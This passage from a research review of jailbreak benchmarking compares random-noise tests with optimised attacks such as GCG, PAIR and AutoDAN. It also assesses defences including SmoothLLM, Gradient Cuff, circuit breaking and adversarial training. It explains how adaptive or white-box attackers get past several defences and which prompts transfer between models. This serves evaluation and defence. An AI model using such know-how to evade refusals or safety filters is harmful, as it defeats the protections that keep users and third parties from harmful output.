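Judge errors probably inflated all these rates, and some of PAIR's successes may be fairly harmless because it tends to soften requests. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three open models and found that the judge and the way attempts are counted can decide the outcome of a comparison. Changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of DeepInception and a rewriting attack. Attacks that used less common languages succeeded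 96.0% of the time when a keyword list judged the replies, but 2.7% when a language model did.

### Seven models tested both ways

*HarmBench* (2024) reports results for 18 attack methods and 33 models. Seven of its models also appear in Vega and colleagues' noise tests, which makes a rough comparison possible. The attacks in the table below differ in what they search over:

- GCG uses the model's gradients to search for a string of tokens to add to the request. The result usually looks like gibberish.
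- AutoDAN starts from jailbreak prompts written by people and evolves them, keeping the text readable.
- PAIR, as before, has a language model rewrite the request.

The noise column averages all six kinds of random edit, using the thresholds matched to human labels. R2D2 is closely related to Zephyr and was adversarially trained against GCG.

| Model | Plain request | Random edits | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN |
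|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 2 13B | 14.0% | 21.5% | 30.0% | 15.0% | 0.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 15.1% | 24.2% | 32.5% | 9.3% | 0.5% |
| Vicuna 13B | 32.0% | 46.2% | 67.0% | 47.5% | 65.5% |
| Vicuna 7B | 41.3% | 55.6% | 65.5% | 53.5% | 66.0% |
| R2D2 | 62.0% | 76.0% | 5.5% | 48.0% | 17.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 65.3% | 84.3% | 69.8% | 52.5% | 71.5% |
| Zephyr 7B | 85.6% | 95.0% | 69.5% | 58.8% | 75.0% |

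The first two columns come from Vega and colleagues and the last three from *HarmBench*. The next table gives the Spearman correlation between random edits and each attack, again calculated for this report. It also includes TAP, which resembles PAIR but tries several rewrites at once and drops the weak ones.

| Attack | All seven models | Without R2D2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| GCG | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| PAIR | 0.86 | 0.89 |
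| TAP | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| AutoDAN | 0.86 | 0.94 |

Among the six models without adversarial training, ranking by failure rate under noise gives nearly the same order as ranking by failure rate under any of the attacks. Adding R2D2, which was adversarially trained, reduces the correlation between noise and GCG to 0.57, because R2D2 has the third-highest failure rate under noise and the lowest under GCG. GCG is also the attack evaluators would most like to avoid running, because it needed about 20 minutes to produce one prompt on a model of this size, over 300 times as long as 25 random edits.

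These correlations are weak evidence. With seven independent models, a correlation would have to reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5% level, and these seven are not independent. Vicuna is built on Llama 2, and Mistral, Zephyr and R2D2 all started from the same base model. *HarmBench* reports that attack success is very similar within a family of models and varies widely between families, so the data are closer to three groups than to seven separate models. As with image classifiers, differences between groups can account for most of a correlation. Within the closest pairs (the two Llamas, the two Vicunas, and Mistral and Zephyr), the model more resistant to noise was also more resistant to GCG in only one pair, though the GCG results in each pair differed by less than 3 percentage points.

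The two studies also used different requests and judges, so their success rates are not comparable. Llama 2 7B complied with 15.1% of plain requests in one and 0.8% in the other. A quarter of the requests in *HarmBench* ask for copyrighted text, which the models rarely reproduced, and this lowers the highest attack success rates. When only its standard requests are used, the GCG correlation for all seven models stays at 0.57, and the correlation without R2D2 rises to 0.94. The calculation also assumes that both studies tested the same versions of Vicuna.

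All seven models date from 2023 or early 2024, and the relationship may be different for models with newer safety training. More recent open models still differ in how well they resist noise. In *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations* (2026), random changes to the embeddings soon jailbroke GLM-4-9B and Phi-4-mini on almost every request, while a few requests on Qwen2.5-1.5B took far more tries.

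### Plain requests rank the models just as well

These correlations could arise because some models comply with plain requests more often than others, much as differences in clean accuracy can produce such correlations among image classifiers. Evaluators should therefore check whether a model's compliance with noisy requests predicts attack success better than its compliance with plain requests does.

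Plain requests and random edits rank the seven shared models in exactly the same order, so every correlation in the table above would be the same without any edits. Looking only at the requests that each model first refused does not separate the two explanations either, because the net share of these refusals that random edits broke puts the models in the same order again. That share ranges from about 9% for Llama 2 13B to about two-thirds for Zephyr.

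*HarmBench* includes plain requests as a baseline, which allows a comparison across more models, though without noise. The next table gives the Spearman correlation, calculated for this report, between compliance with plain requests and attack success. The first column covers all 19 open models with results for these three attacks. The second leaves out the four models on which GCG succeeded least often, R2D2 and the three Llama 2 models.

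| Attack | 19 models | 15 models |
|---|---:|---:|
| GCG | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| PAIR | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| AutoDAN | 0.97 | 0.94 |

Ranking models by how often they comply with plain requests, each tried once, gives almost the same order as ranking them by AutoDAN's success rate. But compliance with plain requests is a poor predictor of GCG's success rate once the most resistant models are excluded. SOLAR complied with 61.3% of plain requests and GCG succeeded on 57.5%, while Qwen 14B complied with only 16.5% and GCG succeeded on 62.9%. One likely reason for the difference between attacks is that AutoDAN and PAIR write readable prompts, which a model may handle much as it handles plain requests, whereas GCG adds strings unlike ordinary text.

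A noise test has to beat this baseline to justify its extra runs. The earlier result for 4-bit quantisation suggests that it sometimes can when an evaluator compares versions of one model, since random edits revealed damage to Llama 3 that plain requests did not.

Tests with plain harmful requests can also mislead about how well a model resists attacks. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) reports that small models with higher scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, complied less often with direct harmful requests. But they tended to comply more often under SimpleAdaptive, an attack that disguises the request. The paper suggests that these models are better at both recognising openly harmful requests and following disguised instructions. If so, a developer could improve a model's results on plain requests while making it easier to attack.

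### Adversarial training against added strings

R2D2 shows how training can make resistance to noise and resistance to optimised attacks diverge. The developers kept a pool of 180 harmful requests, each with an added string. At every training step, they improved eight of the strings with a few rounds of GCG. They then trained the model to be less likely to give the reply the strings were optimised to produce, and more likely to give a fixed refusal sentence. Ordinary conversations in the training data helped keep the model useful.

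GCG's success rate was 69.5% against Zephyr but 5.5% against the adversarially trained model, and AutoDAN's fell from 75.0% to 17.0%. The drops were smaller for PAIR, from 58.8% to 48.0%, and TAP, from 66.5% to 60.8%. *HarmBench* notes that the protection was weakest against attacks unlike the one used in training. In Vega and colleagues' tests, failures under random edits fell from 95% for Zephyr to 76% for the trained model. An evaluator with only this noise result would underestimate the protection against GCG and overestimate the protection against TAP.

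GCG's 5.5% success rate cannot be R2D2's worst case, because the model complied with 14.2% of the same requests without the added string.

How much the model improves under noise also depends on the kind of noise. R2D2's training used 20-token strings, roughly the length of 25 random characters. Vega and colleagues appended random strings of different lengths to harmful requests, 25 times each, and counted a request as broken if the judge flagged any reply. They also appended such strings to 80 harmless prompts and measured how often the model answered.

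| Characters added | Zephyr: harmful requests broken | R2D2: harmful requests broken | Zephyr: harmless prompts answered | R2D2: harmless prompts answered |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 93.8% | 70.5% | 90.6% | 81.5% |
| 15 | 95.1% | 41.8% | 88.3% | 56.4% |
| 25 | 94.2% | 25.5% | 84.9% | 44.7% |
| 50 | 94.9% | 19.8% | 84.2% | 41.2% |

R2D2 resisted long random strings well, including strings longer than those in its training, but was much weaker against short ones. Adversarially trained image classifiers usually show the opposite pattern, resisting only changes no larger than those used in training. Random deletions still jailbroke R2D2 on 86% of requests, only 10 points fewer than on Zephyr.

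The results on harmless prompts help explain the pattern. R2D2 answered fewer than half of these prompts when 25 random characters were added, and many of its refusals were the exact sentence from its training. Part of what it learned seems to be to refuse anything that contains a long meaningless string. A model with this habit will score well on a test that adds long random strings to harmful requests. Evaluators can detect the habit by adding the same strings to harmless prompts.

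### Circuit breaking

Circuit breaking, the defence that can turn harmful replies into gibberish, also relies on fine-tuning. Vega and colleagues tested two models with this defence.

| Model | Plain request, before | Plain request, after | Random edits, before | Random edits, after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3 8B | 23.6% | 9.4% | 30.5% | 14.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 65.3% | 13.5% | 84.3% | 28.4% |

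After circuit breaking, both models complied with far fewer harmful requests, with or without random edits. On Mistral, random edits still roughly doubled the compliance rate, so the defence had not removed the model's sensitivity to them.

Circuit breaking also looked strong at first, when it was tested with existing attacks. Researchers later designed attacks specifically for it and broke the defended models much more often. The noise test had correctly detected an improvement, but it could not measure how well the defence would resist attackers who adapted to it.

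### Attackers who know the defence

Chen and colleagues measured how much an attacker gains from knowing the defence. In the practical version, the attacker searched for a string of 20 tokens that broke the undefended model, then tried it on the defended one. In the white-box version, the attacker had full access to the complete defended system and ran the search on it directly. Both used the researchers' own attack, which is related to GCG but stronger, on 50 harmful requests. The table gives the range of refusal rates across Vicuna 7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B.

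| Defence | Refused, practical attack | Refused, white-box attack |
|---|---:|---:|
| Filter for improbable text | 70–100% | 0% |
| Examples of refusals added to the prompt | 94–100% | 0% |
| Safety reminder added to the prompt | 86–100% | 0% |
| Trained defensive text added to the prompt | 86–100% | 0–2% |
| Random replacement of tokens | 92–100% | 82–86% |
| Random masking of tokens | 86–100% | 80–88% |

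Every defence looked strong against the practical attack, but the first four failed almost completely once the attacker could search through them. The last two still refused most requests, though the researchers think the randomness in these defences keeps the search from finding their failures. They add that the first four may still be useful, since most real attackers have less access.

The filter for improbable text would probably also do well on a noise test, because it would lower the failure rate by blocking scrambled prompts. Vega and colleagues suggest this kind of filter as a defence against random edits because it needs little compute and someone who edits at random cannot adapt to it. However, the white-box attack still got past the filter on every request.

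The ranking of the undefended models depends on the attack. Under standard GCG, Vicuna refused none of the 50 requests, Llama 3 refused 34% and Llama 2 refused 48%. Under AutoDAN, Llama 3 refused 84% and Llama 2 refused 80%. Under the researchers' strongest attack, none of the three refused any request. Measured vulnerability therefore differs between these models only when the attacker's method or budget is limited, so a claim that sensitivity to noise predicts the ranking has to specify the attacker.

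Chen and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase from a fixed list, and any other reply as a success, even if it was useless to the attacker. The scoring method can make a large difference. When Nguyen and colleagues drew 100 replies to each unchanged request, every request was broken at least once according to a keyword list, but only half were according to a language-model judge. The 0% figures may overstate how much harmful content the attack obtained. The effect of access should be more reliable, because both versions of the test were scored with the same phrase list.

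### Which prompts break which model

A noise test might also help find the requests on which a particular model is weakest. Variation in the results of the attacks themselves limits how accurate any such prediction can be. Hughes and colleagues recorded how many random edits each request needed before one succeeded. When they repeated the attack on GPT-4o mini with different random seeds, the difficulty of the requests correlated at only 0.78 and 0.86 between runs.

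Much of this variation is luck. If each try has a 1% chance of success, the first success comes within 11 tries about 10% of the time and takes more than 229 tries another 10% of the time. When two runs of the same attack correlate at about 0.8, even a perfect measure of difficulty would correlate with a single run at only about 0.9 (√0.8).

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, tested how well a model's weak points can be predicted from a closely related model. They took one-billion-parameter base models trained on 25 datasets, with three training runs per dataset that differed only in random seed. They then gave each base model the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order, which produced 150 models. Each model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times.

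For every pair of models, the researchers correlated the rates at which each prompt avoided a refusal. Because 20 replies give only a rough estimate of each rate, they corrected the correlation r for sampling noise:

corrected r = r / √(ρ₁ρ₂).

Here ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the reliabilities of the two models' rates, estimated by comparing the two halves of each model's replies. If both reliabilities were 0.9, the correction would raise a measured correlation of 0.73 to 0.81.

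The table gives the corrected correlations. The last column is based on the tenth of prompts that worked best on one model. It shows their success rate on the other model as a percentage of their success rate on the first.

| What the two models share | Correlation across prompts | Relative success of the best prompts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Same base model | 0.984 | 99.4% |
| Same data, different training run | 0.811 | 93.1% |
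| Neither data nor training run | 0.779 | 91.9% |

A model's weak points therefore depend much more on its particular training run than on its data. One model's jailbreak success rates account for about 97% of the variation across prompts in another model with the same base, but only about 66% when the second model comes from a new pretraining run on the same data. The most effective of 91 jailbreak templates stayed the most effective in 67% of pairs with the same base model, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs on the same data. A developer who repeats the safety training on the same base model can expect mostly the same prompts to work, but earlier results are less reliable after a new pretraining run.

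An attacker loses less than these template results suggest. The best tenth of prompts from one run still worked 93% as often on a model from another run, so an attacker who uses many prompts can choose them using a related model, even if the best single choice has changed.

The pattern does not seem to come from the judge or from one set of safety examples. Chang and colleagues labelled 1,200 replies from four models by hand, and models with the same base again agreed more closely. This gap in agreement was 0.156 with the human labels and 0.203 with the judge's. It barely changed when they used different safety examples, and it was slightly larger in models with 150 million and 300 million parameters.

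The dataset accounted for about 49% of the differences in overall failure rate between models, the training run for 32% and the order of the safety training examples for 19%, though these estimates are imprecise. About half of the differences therefore came from chance variation in training. Comparisons between developers usually include only one version of each model, so this variation could easily change the ranking of models with similar safety training.

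Chang and colleagues used a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, without random perturbations or attacks that adapt to each model. An adaptive attack might break two related models equally often by finding different prompts for each. But if a jailbreak's success on one model only moderately predicts its success on a model from another run, a noise test on the first model is unlikely to predict that success any better.

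## Why do optimised jailbreak prompts fail when randomly changed?

Optimised jailbreak prompts often depend on an exact string of characters, so a few random edits can stop them working. Developers can use this fragility to detect attacks by randomly changing a prompt that a user has just sent and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. Predicting a model's vulnerability is a different use of noise, in which an evaluator randomly changes plain harmful requests and counts how often the model complies. Even if noise exposes nearly every attack prompt, such prompts may still be easy for an attacker to find.

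### Voting over altered copies

*SMOOTHLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) adapted randomised smoothing from image classifiers to language models. The defence makes several copies of an incoming prompt, randomly changes a fixed share of the characters in each, and runs the model on every copy. A judge then marks whether each reply complies with the request. The defence returns a complying reply if more than half comply, and a non-complying one otherwise. The edits can fall anywhere in the prompt because the defence cannot identify which part the attacker added.

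The defence was tested mainly on GCG, the gradient-based attack that adds a string to a request. Without a defence, GCG succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna and 52% of requests to Llama 2. With two copies of each prompt and 10% of characters replaced, these rates fell to 14% and 3%. With two copies, a harmful reply gets through only if both copies produce one. With more than six copies, both rates could be brought below 1%. GCG needed about 256,000 queries to find each string, and the defence needed around ten to stop it.

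The edits also damage ordinary prompts. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, replacing 5% of characters lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 77% to 64%, even with 20 copies of each prompt. When 20% of characters changed, the model sometimes replied that the prompt was a series of unrelated words. The judge counted such replies as jailbreaks because they contained no refusal phrase.

### How likely is the vote to succeed?

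Robey and colleagues calculated the defence's chance of success by assuming that the string added to a harmful request is k-unstable, meaning that the jailbreak fails if at least k of the string's characters change and works otherwise.

Suppose the prompt has m characters, of which s belong to the attacker's string, and the defence picks M characters at random to replace. The probability that exactly i of them fall in the attacker's string is

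C(s, i) × C(m − s, M − i) / C(m, M),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Adding this up for all i from k upwards gives α, the probability that one altered copy is safe. A small correction allows for edits that happen to replace a character with itself. With N copies, the vote succeeds if at least half are safe, which has probability

Σ C(N, t) × α^t × (1 − α)^(N − t), summed over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N.

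For example, an attacker might write 60 characters of a 100-character prompt, and each copy of the prompt might then have five characters replaced with ones chosen from an alphabet of 100.

| k | One copy is safe (α) | Vote of 5 succeeds | Vote of 11 succeeds |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 91% | 99.4% | 99.99% |
| 3 | 68% | 80% | 89% |
| 4 | 32% | 19% | 10% |

Voting amplifies the more common outcome, so extra copies help when most copies are safe but make a jailbreak more likely when most still jailbreak the model. In that case the developer has to change more characters per copy, which does more damage to ordinary prompts.

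The formula for α printed in *SMOOTHLLM* has C(M, i) where it should have C(s, i). As written, it gives about 0.1% instead of 91% for k = 2. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (Kumarappan and Mehrotra, 2025) uses the correct version.

This guarantee applies only to attacks already known or assumed to be fragile, so it is much weaker than the one for smoothed image classifiers, which covers every change up to a given size. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) avoids assuming fragility by limiting how many tokens the attacker may change, but it assumes that the attacker cannot change some parts of the prompt.

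### Some altered prompts still work

Real attack strings are not strictly k-unstable. Kumarappan and Mehrotra changed different numbers of characters in GCG and PAIR prompts for small versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna. Success rates fell quickly at first and then levelled off above zero. For GCG on Llama 2, the success rate after i scattered changes was close to

0.292 × e^(−0.376i) + 0.013.

On this curve, each additional change removes about 31% of the part that decays. That would happen if the attack relied on a few critical characters and each edit had a 31% chance of hitting one. The last 1.3% does not decay, so no value of k satisfies the strict definition. The success rate of PAIR prompts generally decayed more slowly and levelled off at a higher value.

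Kumarappan and Mehrotra describe the original guarantee as overly conservative. But assuming that every sufficiently altered copy is safe makes the guarantee too optimistic. Their replacement, (k, ε)-instability, allows a copy with at least k changes to the attacker's string to succeed with probability up to ε. The chance that one copy is safe is then at least

α ≥ (1 − ε) × Pr[at least k changes fall in the attacker's string].

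In the paper's worked example, a developer accepts an ε of 5%. The fitted curve first drops below 5% at six changes, so k is 6. Suppose the attacker wrote 100 of a prompt's 240 characters, and the defence replaces 24 of the 240 in each copy. About 98% of copies then have at least six changes in the attacker's string. Each copy therefore has at least a 93% chance of being safe, and a majority vote of three copies stops the attack at least 98% of the time.

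The calculation requires ε to hold for each attack string, but the curve is an average over many strings. Suppose 5% of strings survive every edit and the other 95% always fail after six changes. The average success rate is still 5%, but the vote fails on the 5% that survive, however many copies it uses. Forecasts of repeated attacks have the same problem. A developer would need to measure how survival varies between attack strings before relying on the 98%.

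### A region that noise leaves but does not find

Random changes rarely make a model comply with a plain harmful request. An attack can still find a prompt that works, but random changes then stop it working. These observations are all consistent with a very small failure region.

Suppose an attack finds a 5-unstable string of 96 characters, about the average length for Llama 2 in Robey and colleagues' tests. Every string that differs from it in at most four characters also works, which gives a set of about 3 × 10¹⁴ working strings. But an alphabet of 100 characters allows 10¹⁹² strings of this length, so the chance that a random string is in the set is about 3 in 10¹⁷⁸. Even if there were 10¹⁰⁰ such sets, the chance that a random string is in any of them would be at most 3 in 10⁷⁸.

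A noise test that adds random strings to harmful requests is very unlikely to find a region of strings that jailbreak the model. GCG can find one because gradients indicate which replacements are likely to make a compliant reply more probable, so it can approach the region step by step. Five random changes to a string in that region are enough to move it outside, where the jailbreak fails.

A model that rarely fails under random noise can therefore still have a high attack success rate. Vega and colleagues found that adding random strings raised Llama 2's compliance only from 15% to 20%, while Robey and colleagues found that GCG jailbroke the same model on about half of requests. The two studies used different requests and judges, so the gap is approximate.

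A prompt's fragility also reveals little about how vulnerable the model is. It shows how narrow one failure region is, but not how many others exist or how quickly an attacker can reach them. GCG almost always succeeded against Vicuna, even though its attack strings were easy to disrupt.

### Detecting a steep change in refusals

If a jailbreak prompt sits in a small failure region, the model's refusal rate should change sharply nearby. Hu, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Gradient Cuff*, use this to detect attacks. They define the refusal loss of a prompt as the probability that the model does not refuse it, and estimate it from ten replies. Their detector has two steps:

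1. If the model refuses in more than half of the ten replies, block the prompt.
2. Otherwise, estimate how steeply the refusal loss changes around the prompt, and block it if the slope exceeds a threshold.

To estimate the slope, the detector adds a small random vector to the embedding of every token in the prompt and draws ten more replies. It does this for ten random vectors and combines the changes in refusal loss into an estimate of the gradient. A full check takes 110 replies. Hu and colleagues set the threshold using harmless prompts, so that the detector would block at most about 5% of them.

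The slopes are consistent with a small failure region. For GCG prompts on Llama 2, the median and 75th-percentile slopes were both 1,013, far above the threshold of 429. The identical values suggest that the estimate had reached its ceiling, which happens when the model always complies with the original prompt and always refuses the ten noisy versions.

The next table gives the share of prompts refused, including those that the detector let through but the model refused. The averages also cover requests in an encoded format or another language. SmoothLLM used 110 copies, to match the amount of computation Gradient Cuff used.

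| Prompts | Llama 2, Gradient Cuff | Vicuna, Gradient Cuff | Vicuna, SmoothLLM |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GCG | 98.8% | 89.2% | 55.6% |
| AutoDAN | 84.2% | 49.2% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 77.0% | 69.4% | 24.8% |
| TAP | 95.0% | 57.0% | 43.0% |
| Average of six attacks | 88.3% | 74.3% | 41.3% |
| Harmless prompts | 2.2% | 3.4% | 0.0% |

The slope check accounts for most of the attacks refused on Vicuna. Without this second step, the average refusal rate for attacks was 30% on Vicuna and 70% on Llama 2.

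These figures understate how well SmoothLLM worked. It replaced 20% of the characters in each copy, which often removed the harmful meaning, and the test counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a successful attack. When GPT-4 judged the replies instead, attacks on Vicuna succeeded 46% of the time with no defence, 24% with SmoothLLM and 13% with Gradient Cuff. On Llama 2, attacks succeeded 1.9% of the time with SmoothLLM and 2.8% with Gradient Cuff.

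A false-alarm rate of 3.4% may still be too high for a service that receives few attacks. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, 100,000 prompts include 100 attacks. At Vicuna's rates, the system would refuse about 74 of them, along with about 3,400 harmless prompts. Only about 2% of refused prompts would be attacks, so a developer might prefer to check these prompts further instead of refusing them.

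The two defences also differ in who can use them. SmoothLLM needs only the model's replies, while Gradient Cuff has to change embeddings. In *SoK*, a review of jailbreak defences, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) point out that methods which rely on a model's internals are limited to open models and to developers with full access. They also expect defences that compare replies to several altered prompts to add delay.

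Later attacks have been harder for Gradient Cuff to stop. *Advancing Jailbreak Strategies* (2025) combined GCG with each of two attacks that reword or disguise the request. With Gradient Cuff in place, the two combinations succeeded on Vicuna 57% and 58% of the time.

### Jailbreaks in ordinary language

A jailbreak that works through its meaning does not depend on an exact string of characters. If a prompt uses a fictional scene to justify a harmful request, a few misspelt words leave the scene intact. Edits heavy enough to destroy the prompt's meaning would also make ordinary prompts unreadable.

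Robey and colleagues' results show the difference. The table gives attack success rates on 100 harmful requests, with ten copies of each prompt and 5% of the characters changed in each copy.

| Model | GCG, no defence | GCG, SmoothLLM | PAIR, no defence | PAIR, SmoothLLM |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Vicuna | 58% | 1% | 82% | 47% |
| GPT-3.5 | 34% | 1% | 76% | 12% |
| GPT-4 | 1% | 0% | 50% | 25% |
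| Llama 2 | 2% | 1% | 4% | 1% |

SmoothLLM almost eliminated GCG's successes but only cut PAIR's by about half on Vicuna and GPT-4. The large drop in PAIR's successes on GPT-3.5 shows that some natural-language prompts are fragile too.

*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested six newer open models with 100 natural-language jailbreak prompts, most from public sources. Without a defence, Gemma 4, DeepSeek-R1, OLMo 3.1 and Qwen 3.6 refused all of them, while Phi-4 complied with 24% and Granite 4.1 with 56%. With SmoothLLM, the average compliance rate rose slightly, from 13.3% to 15.2%. Granite's rate fell to 49%, which could easily be due to chance, but Phi-4's rose to 38%.

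The rise for Phi-4 might also be chance, since it was the largest increase in 30 comparisons of models and defences. But a real effect is plausible. Vega and colleagues found that random edits sometimes break refusals, so voting over edited copies could make a model more likely to comply with a borderline prompt.

Some jailbreaks still succeeded when defences changed the wording instead of single characters. The average attack success rate was 16.0% against a defence that votes over paraphrases and similar rewrites. Another defence, which hides random words and has the model fill them in before voting, halved the rate for Granite to 28% but raised it for Phi-4 to 36%. Pratap and colleagues suggest that the model can reconstruct the jailbreak from the remaining words. None of the prompts was designed to defeat these defences, so an attacker who targeted them might succeed more often.

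### Attackers who look for broad failure regions

An attacker who knows that a defence uses noise can search for prompts that still work after random changes. This search is the text equivalent of Rossolini's noise-aware attack on image classifiers.

Robey and colleagues tried an attack of this kind on SmoothLLM. GCG cannot follow gradients through random character edits and a vote, so the researchers used it on a stand-in that changes tokens instead of characters. The resulting strings were no more successful against SmoothLLM than ordinary GCG strings. This is only weak evidence of robustness, because the strings were not optimised against SmoothLLM itself. Chen and colleagues had a similar concern about other randomised defences.

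Hu and colleagues adapted three attacks to Gradient Cuff. Their version of GCG looked for strings that worked on both the original prompt and noisy versions of it, which made the search much harder. The median slope fell from 1,013 to 930 on Llama 2 and from 876 to 636 on Vicuna, but remained well above the respective thresholds of 429 and 131. Refusal rates hardly changed.

The adapted version of PAIR did much better on Vicuna, reducing the refusal rate from 69% to 36% using only the model's replies. It made no real difference on Llama 2. One likely reason for its success on Vicuna is that PAIR rewrites the whole request, so it can choose a meaning that many wordings share, while GCG has to find an unnatural string that still works after random changes.

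If a model fails on a broad region of similar prompts, attacks from that region are harder to detect by their fragility, but the region should also be easier to find by random testing. The test would have to vary the wording or framing of requests, because random character edits are unlikely to turn a plain request into a persuasive story.

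## How should safety evaluations use cheap measures?

A measure that takes little compute can help evaluators decide which models to attack first, but a good result is weak evidence that a model is safe. Instead of adding noise to a model's inputs, evaluators can send it a small sample of known jailbreak prompts, examine its internal activations or add noise to its weights. Of these, the sample of jailbreak prompts has the best evidence behind it.

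### Predicting from models already tested

*Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, by Helm, Liu and Yang, predicts how often a new model will fail on 2,622 jailbreak prompts from its replies to a few of them. Models that reply in similar ways tend to be similarly vulnerable, so earlier tests of similar models help to predict the result for a new one. The researchers call these similarities the models' behavioural geometry. Their method has four steps:

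1. Send the same m prompts to every model, and use a text-embedding model to turn each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. Calculate the distance between every two models i and j as √[(1/m) Σ ‖reply of i − reply of j‖²], where the sum runs over the prompts.
3. Place the models on an eight-dimensional map so that distances on the map match these as closely as possible.
4. Predict the new model's attack success rate from the known rates of models near it on the map.

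The last step only works if somebody has already attacked the other models. Helm and colleagues collected replies from 82 models by 24 providers, and 79 had complete enough data for the prediction test. They repeatedly used 50 of these models to predict which of the other 29 were vulnerable, meaning that their attack success rates were in the top quarter. Fully testing 50 models takes 131,100 replies, so the method suits evaluators who already have such results.

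With 50 prompts per new model, about 98% fewer than the full test, the method identified vulnerable models with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.94. Precision is the share of flagged models that are vulnerable, and recall is the share of vulnerable models that get flagged. The area averages precision over all levels of recall. A perfect method would score 1, and random guessing about 0.25 here.

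Most of that result comes from counting how many of the 50 prompts jailbroke the new model. The final prediction combines that share with the map's estimate, and on average the share received 84% of the weight. The map alone scored 0.87. Adding the map to the count reduced the average error in the predicted success rate by about 5 percentage points with five prompts, but by only 0.3 points with 50. An evaluator who can send 50 known jailbreaks therefore gains little from the map.

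Helm and colleagues repeated the test on one small model, Gemma 3 4B, with 100 different system prompts, which is closer to a developer's problem of comparing many versions of one model. Success rates ranged from 22% to 80% depending on the system prompt. Using 50 jailbreak prompts, the test identified the most vulnerable quarter with an area under the curve of 0.86. In the comparison across models, harmless prompts were about as useful for building the map as a typical category of harmful ones, so some screening may be possible without harmful material.

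The 50 replies per model are also far fewer than the 11,250 that Vega and colleagues used per model to test each kind of random edit, although a smaller noise test would be possible.

However, the method predicts success only for a fixed list of prompts, and an attacker can try others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a success rate of 0.0% in this study, mostly because it returned short content-filter messages. Hughes and colleagues used random edits to jailbreak a model of the same name on 78% of requests. The two studies used different requests and possibly different versions of the model, but the gap is too large to treat the 0.0% rate as evidence of safety.

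### A direction inside the model

An evaluator with access to a model's activations can look for signs of refusal before the model writes anything. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) report a correlation of 0.963 between a position inside the model and attack success in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*. They used system prompts to give Llama 2 13B five personalities, such as "open" or "agreeable", and sent it the same 50 jailbreak prompts under each personality and with no personality prompt. The jailbreak prompts came from LAA, an attack that searches using the model's token probabilities.

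For each of the 300 combinations, they recorded the model's activations just before its reply. They fitted a logistic regression to separate successful jailbreaks from failed ones, which gave a single direction in activation space. They then averaged each personality's positions along this direction and compared the averages with the attack success rates.

The 0.963 correlation comes from an early layer. Its reported p-value of 0.009 is what five data points would give, which matches the five personalities. With so few points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.54 to nearly 1. All the points come from one model under one attack, so we cannot tell from the correlation whether the measure ranks different models correctly.

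Part of the correlation is built into the method. The regression places successful jailbreaks towards one end of the direction, so a personality under which more of them succeed will tend to have a higher average position. A fairer test used 15 role prompts shared online, such as "English tutor", that were not used to fit the regression. The correlation fell to 0.61, so position accounted for about 37% of the variation in success. An evaluator also needs a set of jailbreaks with known results to find the direction.

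Other internal measures have weaker support. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) tested four on 30 pairs of clean and attacked prompts. Only one correlated clearly with attack success (r = 0.46). It measures how much the path of computation through the network changes. This measure accounts for about a fifth of the variation in success, and calculating it requires an attack prompt.

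The personality experiments are more practically useful to evaluators because they show that system prompts unrelated to safety can change how often a jailbreak succeeds. On Llama 2 7B, the same LAA prompts succeeded 2% of the time with no system prompt, 58% with a "conscientious" personality, and 86% with a role prompt for a creative writing coach. When Park and colleagues sent the harmful requests without a jailbreak, the model refused all of them under every personality.

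Testing with plain requests ranked different open models about as well as testing with random edits did, but in this case it would have missed a huge difference between two configurations of one model. That difference depends on the requests used. On two other sets of harmful requests, LAA failed completely against Llama 2 7B under every personality.

### Noise in weights and activations

Random perturbations can also be applied to a model's weights. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, added noise to the weights of four open models and counted how many of 80 harmful requests each altered model answered. They drew a random direction, scaled it in each layer to the size of that layer's weights, and moved the weights different distances along it. Small movements left refusals intact, and the researchers called this region the "safety basin". Beyond it, refusals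 collapsed suddenly, while the models' general abilities declined more gradually.

Their VISAGE score summarises the basin in one number. If θ stands for the weights and d for the scaled random direction, the score is

VISAGE = average of [100 − ASR(θ + αd)], with α drawn evenly from −0.5 to 0.5.

ASR is the percentage of harmful requests that the altered model answers. At α = 0.5, the noise in each layer is half as large as the weights. Averaging over three random directions gave a stable score.

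Peng and colleagues did not compare VISAGE scores with optimised attacks across models, but three of their models also appear in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*. The table shows results from both studies, with success rates for GCG, the gradient-based search for an added string.

| Model | VISAGE | Plain requests answered | GCG success |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3 8B | 90.4 | 0.38% | 66% |
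| Llama 2 7B | 85.3 | 0.19% | 52% |
| Mistral 7B | 82.0 | 1.15% | not tested |
| Vicuna 7B | 77.4 | 2.50% | 100% |

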